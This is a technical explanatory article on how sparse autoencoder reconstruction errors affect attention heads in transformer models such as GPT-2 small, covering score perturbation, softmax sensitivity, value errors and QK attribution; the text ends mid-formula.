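# Reconstruction objectives for sparse autoencoders in the study of attention heads

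## What an attention head reads and how a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates an internal activation of a language model, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because people can often interpret these directions but can seldom interpret the raw numbers. Training usually minimizes the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. But attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another, use only part of the activation, so two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect a head very differently. Researchers who study attention with SAEs therefore have to decide what the SAE should reconstruct.

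### The residual stream and the attention head

Transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and of most language models since, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, which does no computation itself. Each layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

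Much of the research on attention heads uses GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head works with vectors of 64 dimensions.

The heads read a layer-normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed affine map, which Elhage and colleagues fold into the weights that come next. The division rescales the whole vector by a single number that differs from token to token. In GPT-2, only the heads and the MLP receive the normalised version, and the stream itself stays unnormalised. A disturbance at one layer therefore carries through additively to the output, as *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer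 Inference* (2026) points out.

Write x for the normalised stream at one token. A head multiplies it by three matrices, each of size 64 × 768, to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

GPT-2 also adds a bias to each of the three, in the form that *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) sets out. Giving x one extra entry that always equals one absorbs the biases into the matrices, so the formulas can do without them. The head then compares the query of the current token with the key of every token it may look at. The attention score for one such pair is

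s = x_q^T W_QK x_k / √d_head,  where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

Here x_q is the stream at the attending token, x_k is the stream at the token it may attend to, and d_head is 64, so the head divides the dot product by 8. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream before the first layer, so a head reads token order from x along with everything else. Models with rotary position embeddings, a popular later method, apply position information when they compare queries with keys instead of adding it to the stream.

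A softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, over the current token and all earlier ones, so that the weights for one query sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the 64-number average back to 768 dimensions. With A_qk for the weight that token q gives to token k, the head adds to the stream at q

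h_q = W_O Σ_k A_qk v_k

An attention head's computation splits into two parts. The QK circuit, represented by W_QK, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, represented by W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what information the head moves from the positions it attends to. To illustrate the split, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs and leave normalisation aside, the rest of the computation is then linear.

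The sizes of the matrices limit what a head can respond to. W_Q maps 768 dimensions to 64, so there are at least 704 independent directions along which changing x does not change the query. The same holds for the key and the value, though each may use a different set of 64 directions. *Flag Varieties* (2026) gives the ratio of head size to stream size as 0.083 for GPT-2 small and 0.031 for Llama-3.2-1B, a later model with a wider stream and heads of the same size. Each matrix also amplifies some of its 64 directions more than others. The twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions in total, so together they can read the entire stream.

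### The sparse autoencoder

There is no reason to expect each of the 768 numbers in the stream to stand for something. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and different numbers. Neurons inside the MLPs can't be rotated this way without changing the model's behaviour, but they are still hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

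A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

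Sparsity also gives an outside observer some hope of separating the mixed features. If there are 30,000 candidate features, infinitely many sets of activations could produce the same 768 numbers, unless nearly all of the activations are required to be zero.

An SAE is a cheap approximate solver for this problem. For an activation x (here the vector that the SAE copies, for instance the stream before normalisation), the encoder computes an activation f_i for every feature i, and the decoder adds up the features' directions d_i in those proportions:

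f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, b_e and b_d are learned biases, and each d_i has length one. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total feature activation, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

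The L1 penalty has the side effect of pulling every activation towards zero, including those of features that should be strongly active. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty. Its TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the squared error alone. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten variants of the original design and observes that most came from attempts to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

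This loss has no term for the attention head, so it penalizes errors of equal size equally in every direction, whether or not W_Q, W_K or W_V would pick them up. Bricken and colleagues knew that their training ignored features' downstream effects. They considered this an advantage because those effects could then serve as an independent check on the features the SAE found. An objective that takes the head into account makes that check less independent.

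A low loss doesn't guarantee good features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could assign a separate direction to every possible activation and copy each one perfectly while revealing no structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore distinguishes between copying the activation, recovering the structure behind it, and preserving the model's behaviour.

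### How researchers score a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many other scores change with it.

Variance explained measures how closely an SAE reconstructs activations. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

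Other measures look at what the model does with the copy. The experimenter runs the model, replaces the activation with its reconstruction partway through (this is splicing), and lets the remaining layers carry on. If P is the model's original probability distribution over the next token and Q the distribution after the splice, the KL divergence is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly. The increase in cross-entropy is a narrower measure. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the increase is how much this rises, on average, after the splice. Gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others, so the average can stay flat while individual predictions shift. The KL divergence does not allow such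 cancelling.

Many papers convert these numbers into a percentage. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses "loss recovered", which is 100% when splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0% when it raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the equivalent score for the KL divergence. Zeroing is a weak baseline, at least for the residual stream, because it damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The raw increase in cross-entropy is therefore a less misleading measure.

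None of these measures is computed from attention patterns. Variance explained is computed before any head reads the reconstruction, and the other scores are computed after all the later heads and MLPs have run.

### Two behaviours that depend on attention

It is easier to test whether a head still works on a task where researchers already know what the head does. Induction is the simplest such task. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the model predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The head must attend from the second A to the B that followed the first A, and it must raise the probability of B.

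Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token to the residual stream, so the stream at B now records that A came just before. The later one, the induction head, uses this information to form part of B's key. When A appears again, its query matches this key, the head attends to B, and the OV circuit copies B towards the output. The match depends on the information about A, which is only part of what the stream at B contains, so a reconstruction that loses it breaks the behaviour even if it preserves the identity of B perfectly.

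The second task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores before the final softmax, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Baselines vary with the set-up, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

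Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Among these, the name-mover heads produce the answer. At the last token of the prompt, they attend back to the names, mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59), and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. To check the copying, the researchers passed the stream at various name tokens through each head's OV matrix and on to the output. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

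The name movers skip "John" because of heads in earlier layers. Some of these, including two induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads then move this information to the last token, where it enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to "John". They do this through two signals, one for the name and a stronger one for its position. Substituting outputs of the S-inhibition heads in which both signals pointed the wrong way lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The task is a demanding test for an SAE because the answer depends on a signal that a few heads write and a few others read.

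The account of the circuit is incomplete. Its 26 heads reproduce 87% of the logit difference on their own, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model to very different degrees. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. An SAE could disrupt the name movers just as badly while barely changing the model's answer, so a test on this task has to compare the heads' attention patterns as well as the final prediction.

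## How a reconstruction error changes what a head does

When a researcher splices an SAE's reconstruction into the residual stream, the heads that read it compute their queries, keys and values from a slightly wrong vector. Errors in the queries and keys change where a head attends, and errors in the values change what it moves from there.

Most of the published mathematics on such errors comes from engineering. A language model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In long texts the cache takes up so much memory that engineers store smaller approximations, and they need to know how much these change attention. Some of the approximations closely resemble SAEs. *FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each key and value as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary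 (eight out of 4,096 in one experiment) and fits the dictionary by squared error alone.

The analogy is imperfect because a splice also changes the queries, while a compressed cache leaves the current query exact. Many of the analyses also treat errors as random noise, but an SAE's errors can be systematic, such as when the dictionary lacks a feature that is active throughout a text. The steps below without a cited source are original derivations that extend the results on keys and values to the residual stream.

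### From the stream to the attention score

Let e_q be the error in the normalised stream at the attending token and e_k the error at the token it may attend to, so that the head receives x_q + e_q and x_k + e_k. Multiplying out the attention score gives

ŝ = s + (e_q^T W_QK x_k + x_q^T W_QK e_k + e_q^T W_QK e_k) / √d_head

The reconstructed score is the true score s plus three error terms. Two are linear in the errors: one multiplies the query-side error by the true key, and the other multiplies the true query by the key-side error. The third is the product of the two errors, which shrinks a hundredfold when both errors shrink tenfold. *DeCo-Attention* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the score in the same way for a video generator that computes with 4-bit queries and keys. Correcting only the linear terms, and only along 32 directions, reduced the error in the attention output from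 18.7% to 2.8% on the most sensitive layers, so the product term was evidently small there. The product term is less safe to ignore for SAEs, because even an SAE that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error about 0.3 times as long as the activation's typical distance from its average.

An error e_k on the key side alone shifts the score by x_q^T W_QK e_k / √d_head. For a given query, this shift depends only on the component of e_k along W_QK^T x_q, so error in the 767 orthogonal directions doesn't affect the score. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *HeadQ*, tested the same idea on compressed keys in Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Correcting each key only along the direction that affected the current query's score removed nearly all the damage to the attention pattern, but left the squared error of the keys at about 98% of its original value.

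Different queries pick up different directions, so a measure of the error has to average over them. Squaring the shift and averaging gives

E[(ŝ − s)²] = e_k^T W_QK^T C_q W_QK e_k / d_head,  where C_q = E[x_q x_q^T]

The matrix C_q measures the typical size of the attending tokens' streams in each direction. The formula holds e_k fixed while the query varies, which is an approximation when the two depend on each other. *A²ATS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for an error δk in the key itself. Before the division by √d_head, the expected squared error is δk^T H δk, where H is the average of q q^T over queries. Substituting δk = W_K e_k and q = W_Q x_q gives the formula above.

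Ordinary squared error, e_k^T e_k, is the same expression with the identity matrix in the middle. The two measures rank errors the same way only if W_QK^T C_q W_QK is a multiple of the identity. This is impossible for a single head in GPT-2 small, because the matrix has rank at most 64 and the stream has 768 dimensions. He, Xing and colleagues found that H is far from a multiple of the identity even within the space of the keys. When they fitted approximate keys by minimizing the weighted error instead of the squared error, the attention scores were consistently more accurate.

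For an error e_q in the query, the query and key swap roles. The expected squared score error is then e_q^T W_QK C_k W_QK^T e_q / d_head, where C_k is the average of x_k x_k^T over the tokens the head may attend to.

*KV-COBRA* (2026) describes a problem with compressing keys by squared error, which ranks directions by how much the keys vary along them. A direction's effect on attention depends on the keys' variance multiplied by the queries' variance, at least if the compression error in each direction grows with the keys' variance. Squared error therefore undervalues directions in which keys barely differ but queries are large. SAE training runs the same risk, because learning a feature for a low-variance direction reduces squared error only slightly, however strongly W_QK amplifies that direction. One could instead train on error weighted by the queries' variance, though that raises other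 questions.

How much this matters depends on how coarse the approximation is. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, stored the keys and values of the language model Qwen3-8B at a little over two bits per number. With a method that ignored the queries, average accuracy on five reasoning and coding benchmarks fell from 70.8% to 10.1%. With directions chosen from the queries and attention weights, it was 69.6%. OSCAR also clips extreme values, so the choice of directions may not explain the whole gap. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, isolated the effect of the weighting better by running their method with and without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions performed alike at 2.5 bits per number. At 2 bits, the unweighted version deteriorated sharply as texts grew longer, while the weighted one hardly did. A sufficiently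 accurate SAE might likewise do just as well with plain squared error, but whether existing SAEs are that accurate has to be measured.

### What the softmax forgives

A changed score doesn't always change the attention pattern. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens and scores each key as 4 times its component along a direction v. Key A has a component of 1.0 and key B has a component of 0.5, so their scores are 4 and 2 and their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The table shows the effect of adding errors of length 0.6 to one or both keys.

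| Error | Total squared error | Scores of A and B | Attention to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| On A, in a direction the head doesn't read | 0.36 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| On A, against v | 0.36 | 1.6 and 2.0 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| On both, against v | 0.72 | 1.6 and −0.4 | 0.88 and 0.12 |

Two errors have the same squared error, but one does not change the attention pattern and the other makes the head attend most to the wrong token. The error on both keys has the largest squared error in the table, and it does not change the pattern either.

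That last case holds for any number of tokens. If δ_j is the error in the score of token j, the disturbed attention weight is

â_j = a_j exp(δ_j) / Σ_l a_l exp(δ_l)

as He, Zhang and colleagues write it. When every δ_j is the same, the exponentials cancel. Ruiz Williams concludes that key errors can have an arbitrarily large squared error and leave attention exactly as it was. They need only shift all keys by the same vector or be perpendicular to the query.

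The invariance also means that an error in the query matters only along directions in which the available keys differ from one another. A query-side error e_q changes the score of token j by e_q^T W_QK x_j / √d_head. Any component shared by all the x_j adds the same amount to every score and cancels. The measure for query errors should therefore use, in place of C_k, the covariance of the streams that the head can currently attend to, with each token weighted by its attention.

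For small score errors, the change in the attention pattern is approximately

â − a ≈ (diag(a) − a a^T) δ

or, for each token separately, a_j (δ_j − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average score error under the attention weights. The matrix diag(a) − a a^T has the attention weights on its diagonal, minus the products of all pairs of weights. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, uses it as the derivative of the softmax.

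Because of the factor a_j, a small error in the score of a token with almost no attention has almost no effect. A token with a weight of 0.001 rises to only 0.0027 if its score is too high by 1, and the error would have to be about 6.9 to raise the weight to 0.5. But errors at many such tokens can add up. If 1,000 tokens together hold a tenth of the attention and all their scores are too high by 1, their share rises to 23%.

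Small errors also matter less when the head puts nearly all its attention on one token. If only token j's score is wrong, by δ_j, its weight a_j changes by about a_j (1 − a_j) δ_j. The multiplier a_j (1 − a_j) is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. A head that divides its attention evenly between two tokens is about 25 times as sensitive to a small error as one that puts 99% of its attention on a single token.

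The approximation is inaccurate when the errors are large. In the example, the error against v lowers A's score by 2.4. The linear formula predicts that A's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.63, but the weight actually falls to 0.40. He, Zhang and colleagues put the approximation's limit at centred errors (δ_j − δ̄) of about 1, beyond which the exponential amplifies errors and most of the attention can move to another token.

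Within its limits, the approximation predicts well how much an error disturbs attention. The KL divergence between the true and the disturbed pattern is approximately ½ Σ_j a_j (δ_j − δ̄)², half the weighted variance of the score errors. Ruiz Williams compared this quantity with the squared error of the keys as a predictor of which compressed keys would disturb attention most. On GPT-2 small, its rank correlation with the actual KL divergence was 0.995, against 0.329 for squared error. On Mistral 7B, the largest of the six models, the figures were 0.997 and 0.376. The correlation was lowest on Pythia-160M, at 0.696 against 0.031 for squared error. Some heads in that model attended very sharply, and errors often changed which token received the most attention.

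Squared error can even misrank two reconstructions by how much they disturb attention. Ruiz Williams also compared two methods of compressing GPT-2's keys to three bits per number. The method with more than three times the squared error disturbed the attention pattern less, with a KL divergence of 0.035 against 0.059. In another test, he gave GPT-2's stored keys errors of equal size, either in directions that changed the scores or in random directions. Errors in the score-changing directions changed the next-token prediction at least ten times as much, by average KL divergence. This second test is the closest published analogue to the comparison in the table.

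There is also a bound that holds for errors of any size. Nair proves that two attention patterns are never more than half as far apart as the score vectors that produced them:

‖â − a‖ ≤ ½ ‖δ‖

with both lengths Euclidean. *Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (2025) has a short proof. For any δ, the number δ^T (diag(a) − a a^T) δ is the variance of the score errors under the attention weights. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared gap between the largest and the smallest value, and that squared gap is at most 2‖δ‖². The variance is therefore at most ½‖δ‖², which means that the matrix never stretches a vector to more than half its length. Going from the true scores to the disturbed ones in many tiny steps extends this from small errors to large ones.

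The error in the pattern is at most half the error in the scores. In the example, the score error has length 2.4, so the pattern error can be at most 1.2, and it is actually 0.68. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the pattern, so we can subtract the average score error first, which lowers the bound to 0.85. Nair shows that the constant ½ can't be made smaller. Errors come closest to the bound when two tokens share nearly all the attention equally.

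The bound stops being useful for long texts. If the scores of 1,000 tokens are each off by 0.1, the error vector has length 3.2 and the bound is 1.6, which is more than the largest possible distance between two attention patterns (about 1.4). *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) proves a companion bound that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The absolute changes in all attention weights add up to at most the largest error in any single score, which is 0.1 in this example.

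Both bounds are worst-case bounds, and neither depends on which tokens the head attends to. They can show that an SAE is safe for a head, but a large bound is not evidence that the SAE does harm.

### Errors in the values

Values reach the output without passing through the softmax. If δv_k = W_V e_k is the error in the value of token k, the error in what the head writes splits exactly into two parts:

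ĥ_q − h_q = W_O Σ_k (â_k − a_k) v_k + W_O Σ_k â_k δv_k

One part of the error in a head's output comes from attending to the wrong tokens, and the other comes from reading the wrong content. *RefineKV* (2026) divides the error in the same way for a cache in which groups of tokens share one approximate key and value.

An error in the attention pattern doesn't change the head's output if the tokens involved have the same value. If A and B in the example have equal values, the output is the same with weights of 0.40 and 0.60 as with 0.88 and 0.12. More generally, the changes in the attention weights add up to zero, so subtracting any fixed vector from all values leaves the first part of the error unchanged. *Read What Matters* (Bhandari, Gretta and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to tighten its error bound. Laus and colleagues account for the values in their measure of key errors. They multiply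 the squared score error at each token by its squared attention weight and by the squared distance between what the token contributes and the head's current output. A reconstruction can therefore change the attention pattern visibly and barely change the output. It can also change the output while barely changing the pattern, because W_V may read directions that W_Q and W_K ignore.

In the second part, each value error is weighted by the attention its token receives. An error in A's value has about 7 times the effect of an error of the same length in B's, or 55 times the effect on squared error. Ruiz Williams tested this weighting on the language model Qwen2. The actual squared error of the output had a rank correlation of 0.984 with value errors weighted by squared attention and 0.492 with unweighted value errors.

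This weighting assumes that errors at different tokens are unrelated, so they partly cancel when the head averages them. If a head attends equally to 100 tokens, the average of unrelated errors of equal size is about a tenth as long as each error. An error that is the same at every token doesn't shrink, because the attention weights sum to one. A missing feature that is active throughout a text would produce this kind of error. The softmax cancels it in the keys, but in the values it reaches the output in full. Bhandari and colleagues don't assume that errors are unrelated, and their bound on the output error grows as the errors line up more across tokens.

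Rounding the queries and keys seems to do more damage than rounding the values. On the most sensitive layers of the video generator Wan2.2, He, Zhang and colleagues measured an average output error of 30% when they rounded only the queries and keys to 4 bits, and 7% when they rounded only the attention weights and values. They attribute the difference to the exponential in the softmax. An SAE's errors in the queries and keys pass through the same exponential, but they differ from rounding errors, so the ratio may not carry over.

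### One head and a whole layer

A single head in GPT-2 small ignores at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions when it computes its keys, so an SAE could get all of these wrong without changing the keys. A whole layer need not leave any such free space, because its twelve heads can together read the entire stream. Adding up the weighted error measure over the heads,

M = Σ_h W_QK,h^T C_q W_QK,h / d_head

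can give a matrix of full rank. The trouble with squared error at the level of a layer is then that it weights directions equally when the heads don't. And since the stream carries the error onwards, every later layer reads it again with its own weights.

The weights can be very unequal. He, Zhang and colleagues found that in Wan2.2, whose heads have 128 dimensions, 32 directions account for about 74% of the keys' total squared length in the median head. Ruiz Williams found a similar imbalance in language models when he corrected compressed keys along the four directions that each head's queries used most. Averaged over six models, this correction reduced the KL divergence in the attention patterns by 81% but the squared error of the keys by only 6%.

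In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the singular value decomposition to split W_QK into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side, with a strength for each pair. They then look for the smallest set of contributions to the stream whose removal would stop a head from attending to a given token. In three tasks, including indirect object identification, most of the signals they found used a single pair.

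Removing some of these signals often had a measurable effect on indirect object identification, even though the stream afterwards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original and nearly the same length. The squared error was roughly 2% of the stream's squared length, which would be very accurate for an SAE. Franco and colleagues chose these signals because they mattered, and an SAE's errors will usually fall elsewhere, but a low squared error doesn't guarantee this.

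In GPT-2 small, a layer's keys and values can depend on every dimension of the stream, but this isn't possible in newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose heads share keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 query heads of 128 dimensions each, but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads use each set of keys and values. A layer's keys together depend on at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions of the stream, and its values on at most another 1,024. At least 2,048 dimensions affect neither. An error in those dimensions at one token can't change that token's keys or values, so it can't affect other tokens through that layer's attention. It can still change where the token itself attends, because the 32 queries have 4,096 dimensions in total and can depend on the entire stream.

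An error in a shared key disturbs all four query heads, so Bhandari and colleagues weight it by the sum of its importance over those heads. Each attending token has four queries that use the key, so the error can affect attention along up to four directions instead of one.

### Normalisation, biases and rotary encoding

The formulas so far concern errors in the normalised stream x, but many SAEs copy the stream before normalisation. Call that vector r and the SAE's error in it ε. If σ is the standard deviation of r's entries, P the operation of subtracting the mean from a vector's entries, and u the vector of length one that points along P r, the error in the normalised stream is approximately

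e ≈ (I − u u^T) P ε / σ

before the learned scale. The same ε therefore does more damage at tokens where the stream is small. The part of ε that adds the same number to every entry disappears, and so, to first order, does the part that points along P r. In Llama models, which divide by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, only the second kind of error disappears.

Normalisation thus removes the error when a reconstruction has the right direction but the wrong length. The L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, and if it shrank the entire reconstruction by the same factor, the heads would still receive exactly the right vector. In practice the shrinkage differs between features and doesn't affect the decoder bias, so normalisation corrects only part of it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that exchanging the directions of two random tokens' activations changed the model's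 predictions 219 times as much, by KL divergence, as exchanging their lengths.

Because of normalisation, errors in directions the head doesn't read also have a slight effect. An error at right angles to the stream makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other components. If the error is 0.3 times as long as the stream, they shrink by about 4%. In the example, an error of that relative size in an unread direction would lower A's score from 4 to about 3.8 and its attention weight from 0.88 to 0.86.

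The division in normalisation makes it harder to trace single features to a head. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) pass each SAE feature's direction through the next layer's normalisation and then through each head's W_Q and W_K to see how the feature changes a token's query and key. The result is an approximation because they normalise each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the whole stream at once. Splitting the reconstruction error e into separate contributions from the features that an SAE missed is approximate for the same reason.

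Biases are the same for the true stream and the reconstruction, so they add nothing to e. The key bias, multiplied by the query, adds the same amount to every score, which the softmax cancels whether or not the query contains an error. The query bias does matter, because a key-side error is multiplied by the full query, including its bias. Computing C_q from vectors with the extra entry of 1, and setting that entry to 0 in e_k, accounts for this.

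Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. W_QK becomes W_Q^T R W_K, where the rotation R depends on this distance, and the weighted error measure has to average over distances as well as queries. Because the encoding rotates the key's dimensions in pairs, an error in a direction that doesn't affect a query's score at one distance may affect it at another. Averaging over many distances makes the two dimensions in a quickly rotating pair about equally important, though the pairs can still differ greatly in importance.

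An alternative is to keep W_QK fixed and rotate the token vectors. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to do this, provided that W_Q and W_K have full rank and no singular values close to zero. Both conditions hold in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The same rotations then apply to the errors.

With rotary encoding, an error that is the same at every token no longer cancels exactly, because rotating each key by its own angle turns equal errors in the stream into unequal errors in the keys. Suppose that in the example the rotation turns B's error 90 degrees away from A's and leaves the true scores at 4 and 2. The error then lowers A's score by the full amount and leaves B's unchanged, so attention moves to 0.40 on A and 0.60 on B, the same as if only A had an error. For neighbouring tokens and slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, the angles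 are nearly equal and most of the error still cancels.

*RoVE* (2026) points out that standard rotary encoding leaves the OV circuit as one fixed matrix for every distance. An error in the residual stream at a given token therefore changes that token's value in the same way wherever the attending token is.

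## The case for reconstructing the whole residual stream

One SAE that reconstructs the whole residual stream can be used to study every head and MLP that reads from it. GPT-2 small would need 12 such SAEs, one per layer, compared with 144 if each head had its own. The per-head SAEs would also not share a set of features, so a "first name" feature in one head's dictionary need not match any single feature in another's.

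With a shared dictionary, researchers can follow information from one head to the next. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written the Zambia feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Their dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from a single set of features (10 million in this case), so the later head read the same feature that the earlier head wrote.

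Reconstructing the whole stream also avoids having to guess what information a head uses, which is easy to get wrong. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had studied because it tracks the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and between the pieces of long words. An objective built around line width could have discarded the information behind those two behaviours.

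However, squared error also involves a guess about which information matters. It favours the directions that vary most, so a residual-stream SAE discards information too. Defenders of this approach can reply that the discarded information is still available in the reconstruction error, which an analysis can keep as a separate term.

### Breaking an attention score into features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method they call QK attribution. It writes the stream at each of the two tokens as a bias, a sum of features and an error:

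x_q = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x_q) d_i − e_q

x_k = b_d + Σ_j f_j(x_k) d_j − e_k

As before, e is the reconstruction minus the true stream, so subtracting it restores the true stream exactly. The attention score is linear in x_q and linear in x_k, which means that one can multiply out the two sums:

s = [ Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k) d_i^T W_QK d_j + terms with a bias + terms with an error ] / √d_head

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the attending token with a feature at the token it may attend to. The factor d_i^T W_QK d_j depends only on the weights of the head and the SAE. The two activations determine how much the pair contributes on a particular text, and the term's sign determines whether the pair raises or lowers the score.

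If 50 features are active at each token, each stream has 52 parts and the score has 2,704 terms. Of these, 2,500 are pairs of features, 101 involve a bias but no error, and 103 involve an error. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

The terms always add up to the true score, however poor the SAE is. Those that contain an error add up to s − ŝ, the gap between the true score and the score after splicing, so they measure how much of the score the SAE's features fail to explain for any head and any two tokens. An exact sum does not show that the features explain the score, because an SAE with no features would also give one, with everything in the bias and error terms. The method is informative when a few pairs of features that people can understand make up most of the score.

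Two details of the architecture complicate the formula. If the SAE reconstructs the stream before normalisation, each part must be normalised before the formula applies. Kamath and colleagues use a linear version of that step. Dividing every part by the number the model used for the whole stream at that token keeps the sum exact. With rotary position encoding, part of the score comes from position information that no feature of the stream contains. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to such models but describe only the standard case.

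### Finding the heads that matter

A model has far too many heads and pairs of tokens to inspect every score. Kamath and colleagues choose which to inspect with attribution graphs, an earlier Anthropic method that traces a prediction back through features. Each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. The original method treated attention patterns as fixed to make these contributions linear, and it summed the contributions of all heads. Its graphs could therefore show that information had moved from one token to another, but not which heads had moved it or why they had attended there.

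Head loadings supply the missing division by head. Take a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer's SAE, with activations f_s and f_t and directions d_s and d_t. Head h contributes

f_s f_t (d_t^T W_OV,h d_s) A_h(t, s)

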